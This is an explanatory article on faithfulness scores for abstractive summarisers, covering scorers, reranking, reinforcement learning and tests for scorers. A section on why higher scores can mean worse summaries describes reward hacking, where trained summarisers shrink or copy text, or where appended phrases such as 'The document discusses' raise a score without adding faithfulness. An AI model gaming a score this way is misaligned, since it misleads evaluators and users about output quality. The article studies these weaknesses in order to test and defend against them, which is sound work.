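# Using faithfulness scores to select summaries and to train summarisers

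## What a faithfulness score is and where it is used

A faithfulness score is an automatic estimate of how far a source document supports a summary of it. A program, the scorer, takes the two texts and returns a number, often between 0 and 1. Such scores became necessary with abstractive summarisers, language models that put a document into new words instead of copying its sentences. Their summaries read well but sometimes state things that are not in the document. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cited studies that found errors of this kind in up to 30% of abstractive summaries. A score can help to count these errors, choose between summaries, or train the model that writes them. Exactly what the score measures matters much more for selection and training than for counting errors.

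### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if its source document supports everything in it, whether or not what it says is true. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes an error made by a summariser that the team had trained on BBC news. One article mentioned a man named Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him an ambassador. He was one, but the summary was unfaithful because the article didn't say so. If an article gets a date wrong, a summary that repeats the wrong date is still faithful. As Kryściński and colleagues put it, fact checking compares a claim with all available knowledge, while a consistency check compares it with one document. A consistency check therefore can't guarantee that a claim is true, but it has the practical advantage that both texts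 are at hand.

Unsupported content is usually called hallucination. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add something from outside it. One of their systems produced an intrinsic hallucination when it called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, because the article described him as a likely candidate for mayor of London. O'Malley's job is an extrinsic hallucination. They argue that true additions can improve a summary, and journalists do often add background. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were false, so a scorer that penalised every addition did little harm with the models of 2020. A model with wider background knowledge presumably gets more of its additions right, so the strict definition does more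 harm there by penalising them.

### Three ways to score a summary

Many scorers use entailment, also known as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A classifier takes the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and its probability for "entailed" is the score.

A second way to score faithfulness is through question answering. In *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), one model turns phrases of the summary into questions, and another answers them from the document alone. Answers that don't match the summary lower its score.

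The third option is to have a large language model judge the summary's faithfulness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that such judges commonly agree best with human judgement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a scorer that also includes in the judge's prompt other summaries of the same article and the errors that human annotators marked in them.

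In *TrueBrief* (2026), a scorer built on a language model rated summaries that people had already checked for hallucinations. The faithfulness scores averaged 0.97 for the 651 summaries without hallucinations and 0.81 for the 185 with them.

### Where the candidates come from

Selecting a summary requires several candidates for the same document. A summariser writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial summaries at each step and extends them all, so it ends with several complete candidates. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so a second run on the same document gives a different summary.

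These rules produce summaries that differ widely in faithfulness. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, compared them on XSum, a large set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, using an entailment-based scorer with a scale of 0 to 100. For BART, an older and fairly small summariser, the best beam-search candidate averaged 61.9, the second best 61.5, greedy decoding 58.9 and random sampling 19.2. For LLaMA-3.2, a newer model, the gap between beam search and sampling was smaller, at 86.1 against 67.3. Beam search therefore produces good candidates that barely differ, while sampling produces more varied candidates with lower average scores. Picking the best of several samples brings a net gain only if it raises the score by more than that gap.

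### Five uses of the score

Two of the uses leave the model alone and change only what the reader gets.

Reranking means generating several candidate summaries for a document, scoring each and keeping the best. Its simplest form is called best-of-n. It needs no training, but it adds computation for every document because each candidate has to be generated and scored. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) generated 16 candidates per article and another 64 summaries to compare them with, a total of 80 for each summary that a reader sees.

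Filtering outputs means discarding every candidate whose score falls below a threshold, even if nothing remains. It takes little computation, but it leaves some documents without a summary unless a person writes one, and some of the blocked summaries were fine. By a rough calculation from the score distributions in *TrueBrief*, a threshold of 0.9 would have blocked at least three quarters of the hallucinated summaries (about 140) and at most a quarter of the clean ones (up to 160).

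The other three uses change the model, so most of the cost falls before anyone uses it.

Developers can filter the training data by scoring each human-written summary once, dropping the unsupported ones and training on the rest as usual. Filtering can remove a lot of data. When Roit and colleagues filtered XSum with an entailment scorer, 60% of the training set remained.

Faithfulness scores can also be used to label preference pairs. The summariser writes two summaries of the same document, the scorer marks one as better, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse. Ye and colleagues did this using only source documents, without human-written summaries or human labels. They used two scorers and discarded every pair on which the two disagreed. This approach takes compute to generate and score two summaries per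 document, including those in discarded pairs, and to train the summariser.

The last use of the score is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The summariser (the policy) writes a summary, the scorer rates it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards summaries that rate higher. A penalty (the KL penalty) usually limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. The scorer's speed matters because this cycle repeats many thousands of times. An entailment score takes a single pass through a network, as Roit and colleagues note, whereas question answering has to generate questions and answers first. Training itself also takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their reward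 came from a model of human preferences, and they used 2020 hardware, so the figure gives only an order of magnitude. Once trained, the summariser needs neither a scorer nor extra candidate summaries.

### Three datasets, and a flaw in one of them

Most of the reported gains come from three collections of documents with human-written summaries.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles. They removed each article's introductory sentence and used it as the summary of the rest. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. About 83% of the two-word sequences in the summaries do not occur in the article, compared with roughly 54% in the second collection, CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail has about 288,000 training articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a few bullet-point highlights that researchers join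 into one summary. The third collection, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million of these posts down to 123,169, partly by keeping only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and later work often uses their version.

Many of XSum's reference summaries are unfaithful because of how the dataset was built. A journalist who gives a name or number in the opening sentence need not repeat it, so once that sentence is removed to serve as the summary, the rest of the article may not support it. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of these summaries. In 76.9% of them, all three marked at least one word in common as unsupported. The remaining 23.1% count as faithful, which is rather lenient because errors that only two annotators noticed are ignored. The literature often rounds this figure down. Roit and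 colleagues, for example, write that only 20% of the references are entailed by their articles, while their own raters found 23.6% on 100 test articles. By comparison, an entailment scorer that passes 60% of the training references looks lenient.

A model that imitates XSum references therefore learns to add unsupported details as part of the style. Measures of similarity to the reference, such as ROUGE (which counts shared words), then partly reward these additions. XSum also leaves more room for improvement than usual. Before any training for faithfulness, the supervised summarisers of Roit and colleagues had an entailment rate of 64% on XSum and 94% on TL;DR, so a method that gains twenty points on XSum could gain at most six on TL;DR.

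### Measuring how much a summary copies

The safest way for a summariser to be faithful is to copy from the source. Durmus and colleagues had people rate sentences from several summarisers, after removing any that exactly matched all or part of a source sentence. The best system scored 95 for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, and 61 on XSum, where they do not. Any claim of better faithfulness therefore needs an accompanying measure of extractiveness, which is how much of the summary comes word for word from the source.

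The standard pair of measures comes from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*. Their procedure walks through the summary and at each position marks the longest run of words that also appears in the article. Each such run is a fragment *f* with a length |*f*|, and |*S*| is the number of words in the summary:

coverage = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ |*f*|

density = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ |*f*|²

A ten-word summary with two fragments, one of three words and one of four, has a coverage of 7/10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the same seven words formed a single fragment, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would be 49/10 = 4.9. A twenty-word sentence copied whole has a coverage of 1 and a density of 20.

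Coverage thus measures how much vocabulary a summary shares with its source, and density measures how much of it is copied in long stretches. If coverage rises and density hardly changes, the summariser may have stopped adding names and numbers that are not in the source, which is a desirable change. Starting levels differ widely between datasets. The supervised summarisers of Roit and colleagues had coverage of 69% and density of 0.79 on XSum, 91% and 3.86 on TL;DR, and 95% and 5.5 on CNN/DailyMail, where the model had been trained on TL;DR.

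### Why a higher score can mean a worse summary

A good summary is supported by the document, complete on the main points and readable. A faithfulness score is a proxy for only part of this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general situation with Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper expresses the gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the proxy reward and lowers the true objective.

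Part of the gap comes from random error in the scorer. Suppose ten candidates are equally faithful and the scorer is slightly off on each, at random. The top-scoring candidate is then the one with the largest error in its favour, so its score overstates how good it is. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but that alone does not make the chosen summary worse. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once, and the bad case is when it rises and then falls.

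Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model, each with a weaker penalty for departing from the initial model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people's ratings fell while the predicted ratings did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

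The rest of the gap would remain even if the scorer never made a mistake. A document always entails its own first sentence, so, as Maynez and colleagues warned, a summariser that copies that sentence gets a perfect entailment score whatever the rest of the document says. A summary that says almost nothing is just as unlikely to be marked down. The size of the problem depends on how strongly the score is optimised. Reranking can only pick from texts that the model would have written anyway, while reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more common, including kinds that the model hardly ever produced before. In an experiment with answers written from retrieved passages, the share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9% while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *Copying Is Not Grounding*).

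## Choosing a scorer and testing it first

How easily a summariser can exploit a faithfulness score depends on how the scorer calculates it. Most scorers split the source and the summary into pieces, compare the pieces and average the results. The details of each step affect which errors the scorer misses.

### How the main scorers compute a number

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and early attempts to score summaries with them worked poorly (in one, reranking by entailment increased the number of errors). In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to feeding in whole documents. In their example, the article has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which has no support in the article. An entailment model that received both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Their scorer, SummaC, runs such a model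 on every pair of source and summary sentences, here twelve pairs, and keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence. The score is the mean of these three maxima (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04), which is 0.67.

Because the score is a mean, deleting the unsupported sentence correctly raises it to 0.985. But adding a fourth sentence copied from the article would also raise it, to about 0.75, without fixing the error. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small learned function of all the probabilities for a summary sentence, so that one spuriously high value matters less. Both versions can fail when a summary sentence merges facts from two source sentences, since neither entails it alone.

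Question-answering scorers differ mainly in where the questions come from. FEQA takes them from the summary, so it can find unsupported statements but not omissions. QuestEval also takes questions from the source, and a summary that leaves out the answers loses points. This gives some protection against summaries that say very little, but a low score doesn't necessarily indicate an error. A third question-answering scorer, QAFactEval, appears in several of the tests below.

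AlignScore, from 2023, compares larger pieces of text. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences, finds the best-matching chunk for each sentence and averages the scores, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. Its underlying model was trained on 4.7 million examples covering seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. AlignScore can be brittle. When Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a correct sentence, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02, but misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" only lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.97. They trained a replacement on about a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. The replacement scored the sentence with "2000 ft" 0.86 and the one with "Mari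 Louze" 0.44.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) also concentrates on training data. In one of its two methods, a language model splits a claim into separate facts and writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. It then writes one document that contains all these sentences and another that omits one of them. The claim follows only from the first document, so the scorer has to learn to combine evidence. The best version, with 770 million parameters, was trained on only 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 ordinary entailment examples. MiniCheck rates one sentence at a time against the document and counts anything above 0.5 as supported. Tang and colleagues note that most scorers of this type return values near the ends of the scale. Moving the threshold therefore changes little, and two acceptable candidates will often have almost the same score.

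A language model can be prompted to return, for example, a yes or no, a grade from 0 to 100 or a verdict on each claim. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits a text into claims, and the score is the fraction that are supported. The prompt's wording matters. The *HalluScan* judge checks claims against the context "and general knowledge", which departs from the definition of faithfulness. A judge with that instruction could pass the summary that called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador. Worked examples in the prompt usually help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models with and without nine such examples, and all but one did better with them.

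In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector with 8 billion parameters that writes an explanation before its verdict, which is only a yes or no. They first trained it on examples with explanations from a larger model and then used reinforcement learning. The reward gave one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if the explanation led a weaker model to the right verdict. On 120 items, human raters found its explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

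### Cost, type of output and suitable uses

The costs below are for about 13,000 checks, the size of Tang and colleagues' test set. The costs for FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are rough because they are scaled up from Si and colleagues' figures for 1,200 checks. The last column is a judgement based on speed and type of output.

| Scorer | What it compares | Output | Cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Sentence with sentence | Graded | $0.85 | Reranking, when someone wants to trace a score to particular sentences |
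| QAFactEval | Answers to questions | Graded | $1.87 | Evaluation by a different method from the one used for selection |
| AlignScore | Source chunk with summary sentence | Graded | $0.20 | Reranking; a reward only with safeguards |
| MiniCheck | Document with summary sentence | Graded, but mostly near 0 or 1 | $0.24 | Filtering, and finding the faulty sentence |
| Prompted language model | Whole texts or single claims | Depends on the prompt | $107 (GPT-4), about $166 (GPT-5.2) | Labelling preference pairs, and evaluation |
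| FaithLens | Document with claim | Yes or no, with an explanation | About $1 | Filtering, when a person reviews what the filter blocks |

Any of these scorers is affordable for reranking a few thousand summaries, but the differences in cost become large in reinforcement learning. At these prices, scoring a million three-sentence summaries one sentence at a time would cost about $55 with MiniCheck and $25,000 with GPT-4. Scorers also differ in speed. On one graphics processor, Laban and colleagues measured about 430 documents a minute for SummaC and 23 for QuestEval.

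Splitting each sentence into smaller facts before checking made little difference to accuracy in tests by Tang and colleagues. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of their best MiniCheck model by 1.4, at two to four times the cost.

A yes/no scorer can rank candidates if it checks each sentence separately and the user counts the supported ones. But a three-sentence summary then has only four possible scores, so ties are common and the user needs a second criterion to break them.

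### Why benchmark accuracy is the wrong test

People usually choose a scorer by its accuracy on a benchmark, often LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues built from existing datasets. It now combines eleven of them, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Each item has a source text, a claim and a human label for whether the source supports the claim. A larger MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, led the early entries. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives its score as 77.4%.

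Later results use other measures, so they can't be compared with that figure. Si and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the two labels. On a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and a set of claims that need multi-step reasoning, FaithLens scored 86.4, GPT-5.2 86.1, MiniCheck 80.7 and AlignScore 75.6. Cleaning can change the ranking. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of their benchmark items were ambiguous or mislabelled, and MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine scorers once they had dealt with these. *Just Ask Jev* (September 2026) reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so chance is 0.5. Its detector, Jev, reached 0.755 on the harder of two parts of LLM-AggreFact.

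Averages over such a mixture can mislead anyone who only needs to score summaries. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, AlignScore had an average balanced accuracy of 70.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gets 50%. On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, AlignScore got 52.4%, hardly better than guessing, but it did well on other material, such as answers to search queries, which raised its average. MiniCheck got 69.9% on the same CNN/DailyMail summaries.

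A scorer that classifies summaries accurately, even on the right kind of text, may still be poor at selection, which requires ranking the candidates for one document correctly. If a scorer has only learned that summaries of long technical reports tend to contain errors, it may classify a mixed collection quite well but be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same report. A scorer can also select well but classify badly. Suppose it gives the faithful and unfaithful summaries of one article 0.6 and 0.5, and those of another article 0.9 and 0.8. It ranks the faithful summary higher both times, yet no single threshold classifies all four correctly. A benchmark with yes/no labels also can't show whether a scorer ranks a summary with one error above a summary with three.

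Benchmark builders have sometimes removed information that selection needs. One of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues combined was designed for ranking, and paired a consistent summary with an inconsistent one of the same document. Because the other datasets did not always have such pairs, Laban and colleagues split the pairs up and treated every summary as a separate item.

### Testing the order with minimal pairs

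*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a scorer can pick the more faithful summary in a pair. Annotators made the 889 pairs by taking reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail and introducing a single error into each with the smallest possible edit, such as changing "homegrown" players to "foreign" ones. Length and style are nearly the same within a pair, so a scorer can't use them to tell which summary is more faithful. Some of the references already contain errors, but the edited version is always the less faithful of the two.

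Ma and colleagues measured how often each scorer put a pair in the right order, and compared this with the scorer's AUC over all the summaries. On the 693 pairs for which they had prescribed the type of error, BARTScore, which uses the probability that a summariser gives to the summary, ordered the most pairs correctly (91.9%), but its AUC of 60.1% was only the fifth best of twelve. QAFactEval did well on both measures, with 84.0% of pairs in the right order and the highest AUC, 71.5%. SummaC ordered 68.4% of pairs correctly and had an AUC of 55.9%. Q², a question-answering scorer, had the second-highest AUC but the second-lowest share of pairs in the right order, 65.7%. Someone choosing a reranker by AUC could therefore have picked Q² and got about one pair in three wrong.

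The result for BARTScore may overstate how well it detects errors. Ma and colleagues also found that a BART summariser generally gave the human-edited summaries a lower probability than the summaries it generated itself. Errors inserted by a person may therefore be easier for a scorer based on probability to detect. The errors in a summariser's own candidates were probable enough for it to generate, so BARTScore could easily miss more of them.

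Most scorers did worse on errors made from material in the article than on errors that brought in something new. When the error was a wrong pronoun or reference, SummaC ordered only 46.9% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Subtle edits were also hard. When an annotator changed a building's "communal" elevator shaft to a "private" one, only four of the twelve scorers rated the original higher, although the article mentioned that several businesses used the elevator. AlignScore and MiniCheck did not exist when Ma and colleagues ran these tests, so anyone who wants to use them for selection should test them on the same pairs first.

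Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, cover the other gap, which is whether a score keeps falling as errors accumulate. They set out five conditions for a faithfulness scorer:

- Its values should have a meaningful lower and upper bound.
- They should follow the level of faithfulness.
- They should do so for every type of error.
- The first three conditions and the last should hold across different kinds of text.
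- The scores should correlate with human judgement.

The lower bound was the score of a random summary from the same collection, and the upper bound was the score of the document's own reference summary. One, two or three errors were then inserted into the reference. On XSum, the average FEQA score was 27.9 for the references and 1.2 for random summaries. With one, two and three wrong names or other entities, the references' score fell to 23.2, 20.1 and 15.8. Other types of error hardly changed the score, which was still 26.1 with three of them. ROUGE-1, which is based on single words, rose as such errors were added.

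A test needs real output from a summariser as well as artificial errors. On 250 model-written summaries of XSum articles, FEQA's scores had practically no correlation with the errors that annotators found.

### What raises a score besides faithfulness

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) stress-tests six scorers: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another trained scorer), and GPT-4o-mini prompted for a direct assessment.

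They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included the overlap of word pairs and names with the source, the share of new words, similarity in meaning between sentences, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier labelled it correctly with high confidence, hard if the classifier got it wrong with more than minimal confidence, and medium otherwise. All six scorers did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the medium and hard ones. The other four dropped less on the medium summaries but still had trouble with the hard ones.

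This suggests that the scorers rely partly on the same surface features, although it probably overstates how much. A sensible classifier will often disagree with a wrong human label, so mislabelled summaries tend to end up in the hard group, where even a perfect scorer would appear to fail on them.

The second test is closer to what selection requires. Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits and measured how much the corrections raised each score. They also had a GPT model rewrite summaries in ways that should not affect the score, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, using synonyms or reordering sentences. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were especially sensitive to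 harmless edits, and some scorers' results changed more after these edits than after real corrections. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge consistently scored the corrected summaries higher and remained fairly stable under harmless edits. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of the rewrites, so some may have introduced real errors.

One of these edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary. This raised the score disproportionately for every scorer except QuestEval and the GPT-4o-mini judge, in many cases by at least as much as a correction did. This is expected with scorers that average over sentences, as the SummaC example showed. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the mean would remove the incentive to add such sentences, but then a single mistake by the scorer can give a good summary a low score.

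The third test used phrases without any content, based on word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. One was the sentence fragment "the document discusses", and another asserted that the summary agreed with the document. SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored such a phrase on its own over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Appending one to a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. This gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones.

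Individual cases can be more extreme. In one example, chosen for effect, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4. Appending "The summary entails the information the document discusses" raised the score to 0.76. The phrase alone scored 0.93, and the average of 0.33 and 0.93 is only 0.63, so averaging doesn't explain the whole rise. In another chosen example, adding "The document discusses" raised a MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49. A filter with the usual threshold of 0.5 would still have blocked that summary, but a reranker would have preferred it to the same summary without the phrase.

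One objection is that no scorer was trained on strings like "the document discusses", so its scores for them are a poor guide to how it scores ordinary summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these scorers as suitable for any pair of document and summary, and that it is unclear what would count as a normal input. The objection has some force for reranking, because a summariser will seldom write only such a string, but much less for reinforcement learning, which can make such strings common.

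The phrases hardly affected the GPT-4o-mini judge, but it made more mistakes when the source article contradicted the facts. Ramprasad and Wallace used claims from Wikipedia, each with a false variant and an altered article that supported the false variant. With the original article, the judge scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in only 0.2% of cases. With the altered article, where the true claim is the unsupported one, this rose to 3.1%, and the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported claims shrank. The judge still got about 97% of these pairs right, which is better than most scorers manage on much easier material. Its mistakes are likely to be concentrated in documents that contradict what the model learned in training, such as fiction, corrections of popular myths and news about things that have changed since.

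### An acceptance test for a scorer

A few hundred summaries and some days of annotation are enough to find most of these weaknesses before using a scorer to select summaries or train a summariser. The limits below are rules of thumb.

1. Collect about 200 unfaithful summaries of the kind of document that the summariser will work on, and ask people to correct each with as few changes as possible. Count how often the corrected version scores higher, with ties as failures, and look at each type of error separately. QAFactEval's 84% on BUMP is a reasonable standard. With 200 pairs, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

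2. Paraphrase the corrected summaries and change the format of names and numbers without changing their meaning. The typical change in score should be well below the gain from a correction.

3. Score an empty summary and a content-free phrase, both of which should get close to the minimum. Then append the phrase, or an irrelevant sentence from the source, to the unfaithful summaries. If this raises the score about as much as a correction does, the scorer should not serve as a reward on its own.

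4. If the scorer is a language model, alter some of the sources so that they contradict well-known facts, and check that it still prefers the summary that follows the source.

5. Let the actual summariser write several candidates for each of another hundred or so documents. Ask two people to choose the more faithful of two candidates, without showing them the scores, and compare their choices with the scorer's. These candidates differ in length, style and number of errors, as they will in use, so for reranking this result should count for more than the other four.

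## Reranking samples by their faithfulness score

Reranking is the simplest use for a scorer that has passed these tests. The summariser generates N candidate summaries, and the reader gets the one with the highest score. Because reranking needs no training, it also works with commercial models that users can't retrain. The candidates can come from beam search or random sampling. Random sampling gives more varied summaries, but they are less faithful on average. Users also have to choose N and a way to combine sentence scores into one score for each summary.

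### From sentence scores to one number

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, set out the rule that SummaC also follows. An entailment model estimates the probability *E*(*d*, *s*) that a source sentence *d* entails a summary sentence *s*. For a summary *S* with *n* sentences, the score is

score(*S*) = (1 / *n*) × Σ max *E*(*d*, *s*)

For each summary sentence, the score takes the maximum over all source sentences, because one source sentence is enough to support it. It then averages these maximums over the summary sentences, because all of them should have support.

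Averaging sentence scores can hide an error. Suppose the three sentences of candidate A score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55, and those of candidate B score 0.80 each. A's mean of 0.84 ranks it above B, although one of its sentences is about as likely to be unfaithful as faithful. Ranking by the lowest sentence score puts B first, with 0.80 against 0.55 for A.

The right order depends on what the scores mean. If they are accurate and independent probabilities, the chance that every sentence has support is their product, which is 0.54 for A and 0.51 for B. In that case, the mean picked the better summary by a small margin. But few scorers are that well calibrated. If sentences that score 0.80 nearly always have support, while those that score 0.55 lack it half the time, B is clearly better. Checking some labelled sentences at each score level will show which case applies.

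Ranking by the minimum sentence score also favours short summaries. If a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported sentences, about 14% of fully faithful three-sentence summaries and about 40% of ten-sentence ones will contain such a sentence. The minimum works best when the candidates have about the same number of sentences.

### The first experiments

Falke and colleagues tried their rule on 200 CNN/DailyMail validation articles, with five candidate summaries each. Crowdworkers checked all 1,000 summaries. For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, so the choice between them mattered. The summariser's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Reranking with an entailment model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, reduced this to 28.0%. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 25 times and did the opposite 10 times.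 If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 60 trials.

The 14-point improvement applies only to the 107 articles where reranking could make a difference. Over all 200 articles, a net 15 better summaries is a gain of 7.5 points. Four older entailment models did much worse than BERT on the same 107 articles. Two lowered the share of incorrect summaries by 3 to 4 points, and the other two raised it.

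The result people usually cite is from the test data. Falke and colleagues did not yet have the BERT model when they ran this evaluation, so they used ESIM, an older model, to choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 summaries improved and 14 worsened. If reranking had no effect on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time, so the test doesn't show that reranking by entailment does harm. It also doesn't show whether BERT's gain would have carried over to the test data.

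One example suggests why these models judged faithfulness poorly. An article reported that a house "built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser" and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary sentence claimed that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, probably because nearly every word appears in the source. On 373 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence with the same content, the best model ranked the incorrect one higher 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people.

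### Reranking with scorers made for summaries

In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) cite the ESIM result as a reason to rank with faithfulness scorers instead of general entailment models. That argument relies heavily on a difference of three summaries, but their own experiments are more informative. They used BART to generate ten beam-search candidates per article and ranked these with four scorers, separately and combined. FactCC is a trained classifier, DAE checks the grammatical relations between words in the summary, QuestEval uses question answering, and BS-Fact measures how similar in meaning the summary's words are to words in the source. To combine the four, they fitted a weighted sum to human judgements of faithfulness.

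The results on XSum, by three of the scorers, were as follows.

| Candidates ranked by | FactCC (higher is better) | DAE error rate (lower is better) | QuestEval (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser's own probability | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| BS-Fact | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 |
| Weighted combination | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

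Ranking by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 19 points but did not change the other two scores. FactCC alone would therefore suggest a large gain in faithfulness. The weighted combination scores well in every column, but it includes all three scorers, so this is not independent evidence either.

Human ratings are independent of the ranking. Wan and colleagues had people rate 200 summaries per method and dataset for factual errors, and separately choose the most and least informative of five summaries of the same article. A method's informativeness score is the percentage of times people chose its summary as the most informative minus the percentage they chose it as the least.

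| Method | No errors, XSum | No errors, CNN/DailyMail | Informativeness, XSum | Informativeness, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 32.0% | 81.5% | −20.5 | −23.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 92.5% | 3.0 | −8.2 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Beam search, reranked | 49.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% | 17.7 | 31.0 |

Reranking with the weighted combination raised the share of error-free XSum summaries by six percentage points, but with 200 summaries per method, a difference of that size could be due to chance. On CNN/DailyMail there was almost nothing left to improve, and raters judged the reranked summaries somewhat less informative, although they agreed only weakly with one another on this.

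Lookahead did better than reranking on XSum. Reranking waits until the candidates are complete, and by then all ten may contain the same error. Lookahead uses the score while the summariser is still writing. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, lets the model finish the summary from each of them, and scores the finished texts with BS-Fact. It then adds the score, multiplied by a weight, to the logarithm of the partial summary's probability. This lowers the ranking of tokens that would lead to an unfaithful ending. The summaries have to be finished before scoring because the scorers work badly on fragments. With greedy decoding on XSum, Wan and colleagues reduced the DAE error rate from 65.4 to 64.1 by scoring only the text written so far, and to 60.5 by scoring finished summaries.

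The 13-point gain over beam search is too large to be due to chance. Copying may explain some of it, since the summaries were about 7% less abstractive by Wan and colleagues' measure, while the share without errors was 30% higher in relative terms. Lookahead is also slow, taking 3.0 seconds per summary in their speed comparison, compared with 0.77 for reranking and 0.39 for greedy decoding.

### Training the model on its own best summaries

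To make summarising faster, Wan and colleagues trained a new BART model on the selected summaries, a process they call distillation. The slow method (the teacher) generates a summary of every training article. The new model (the student) is trained on both the human-written reference and the teacher's summary, weighted equally, and then generates summaries with greedy decoding.

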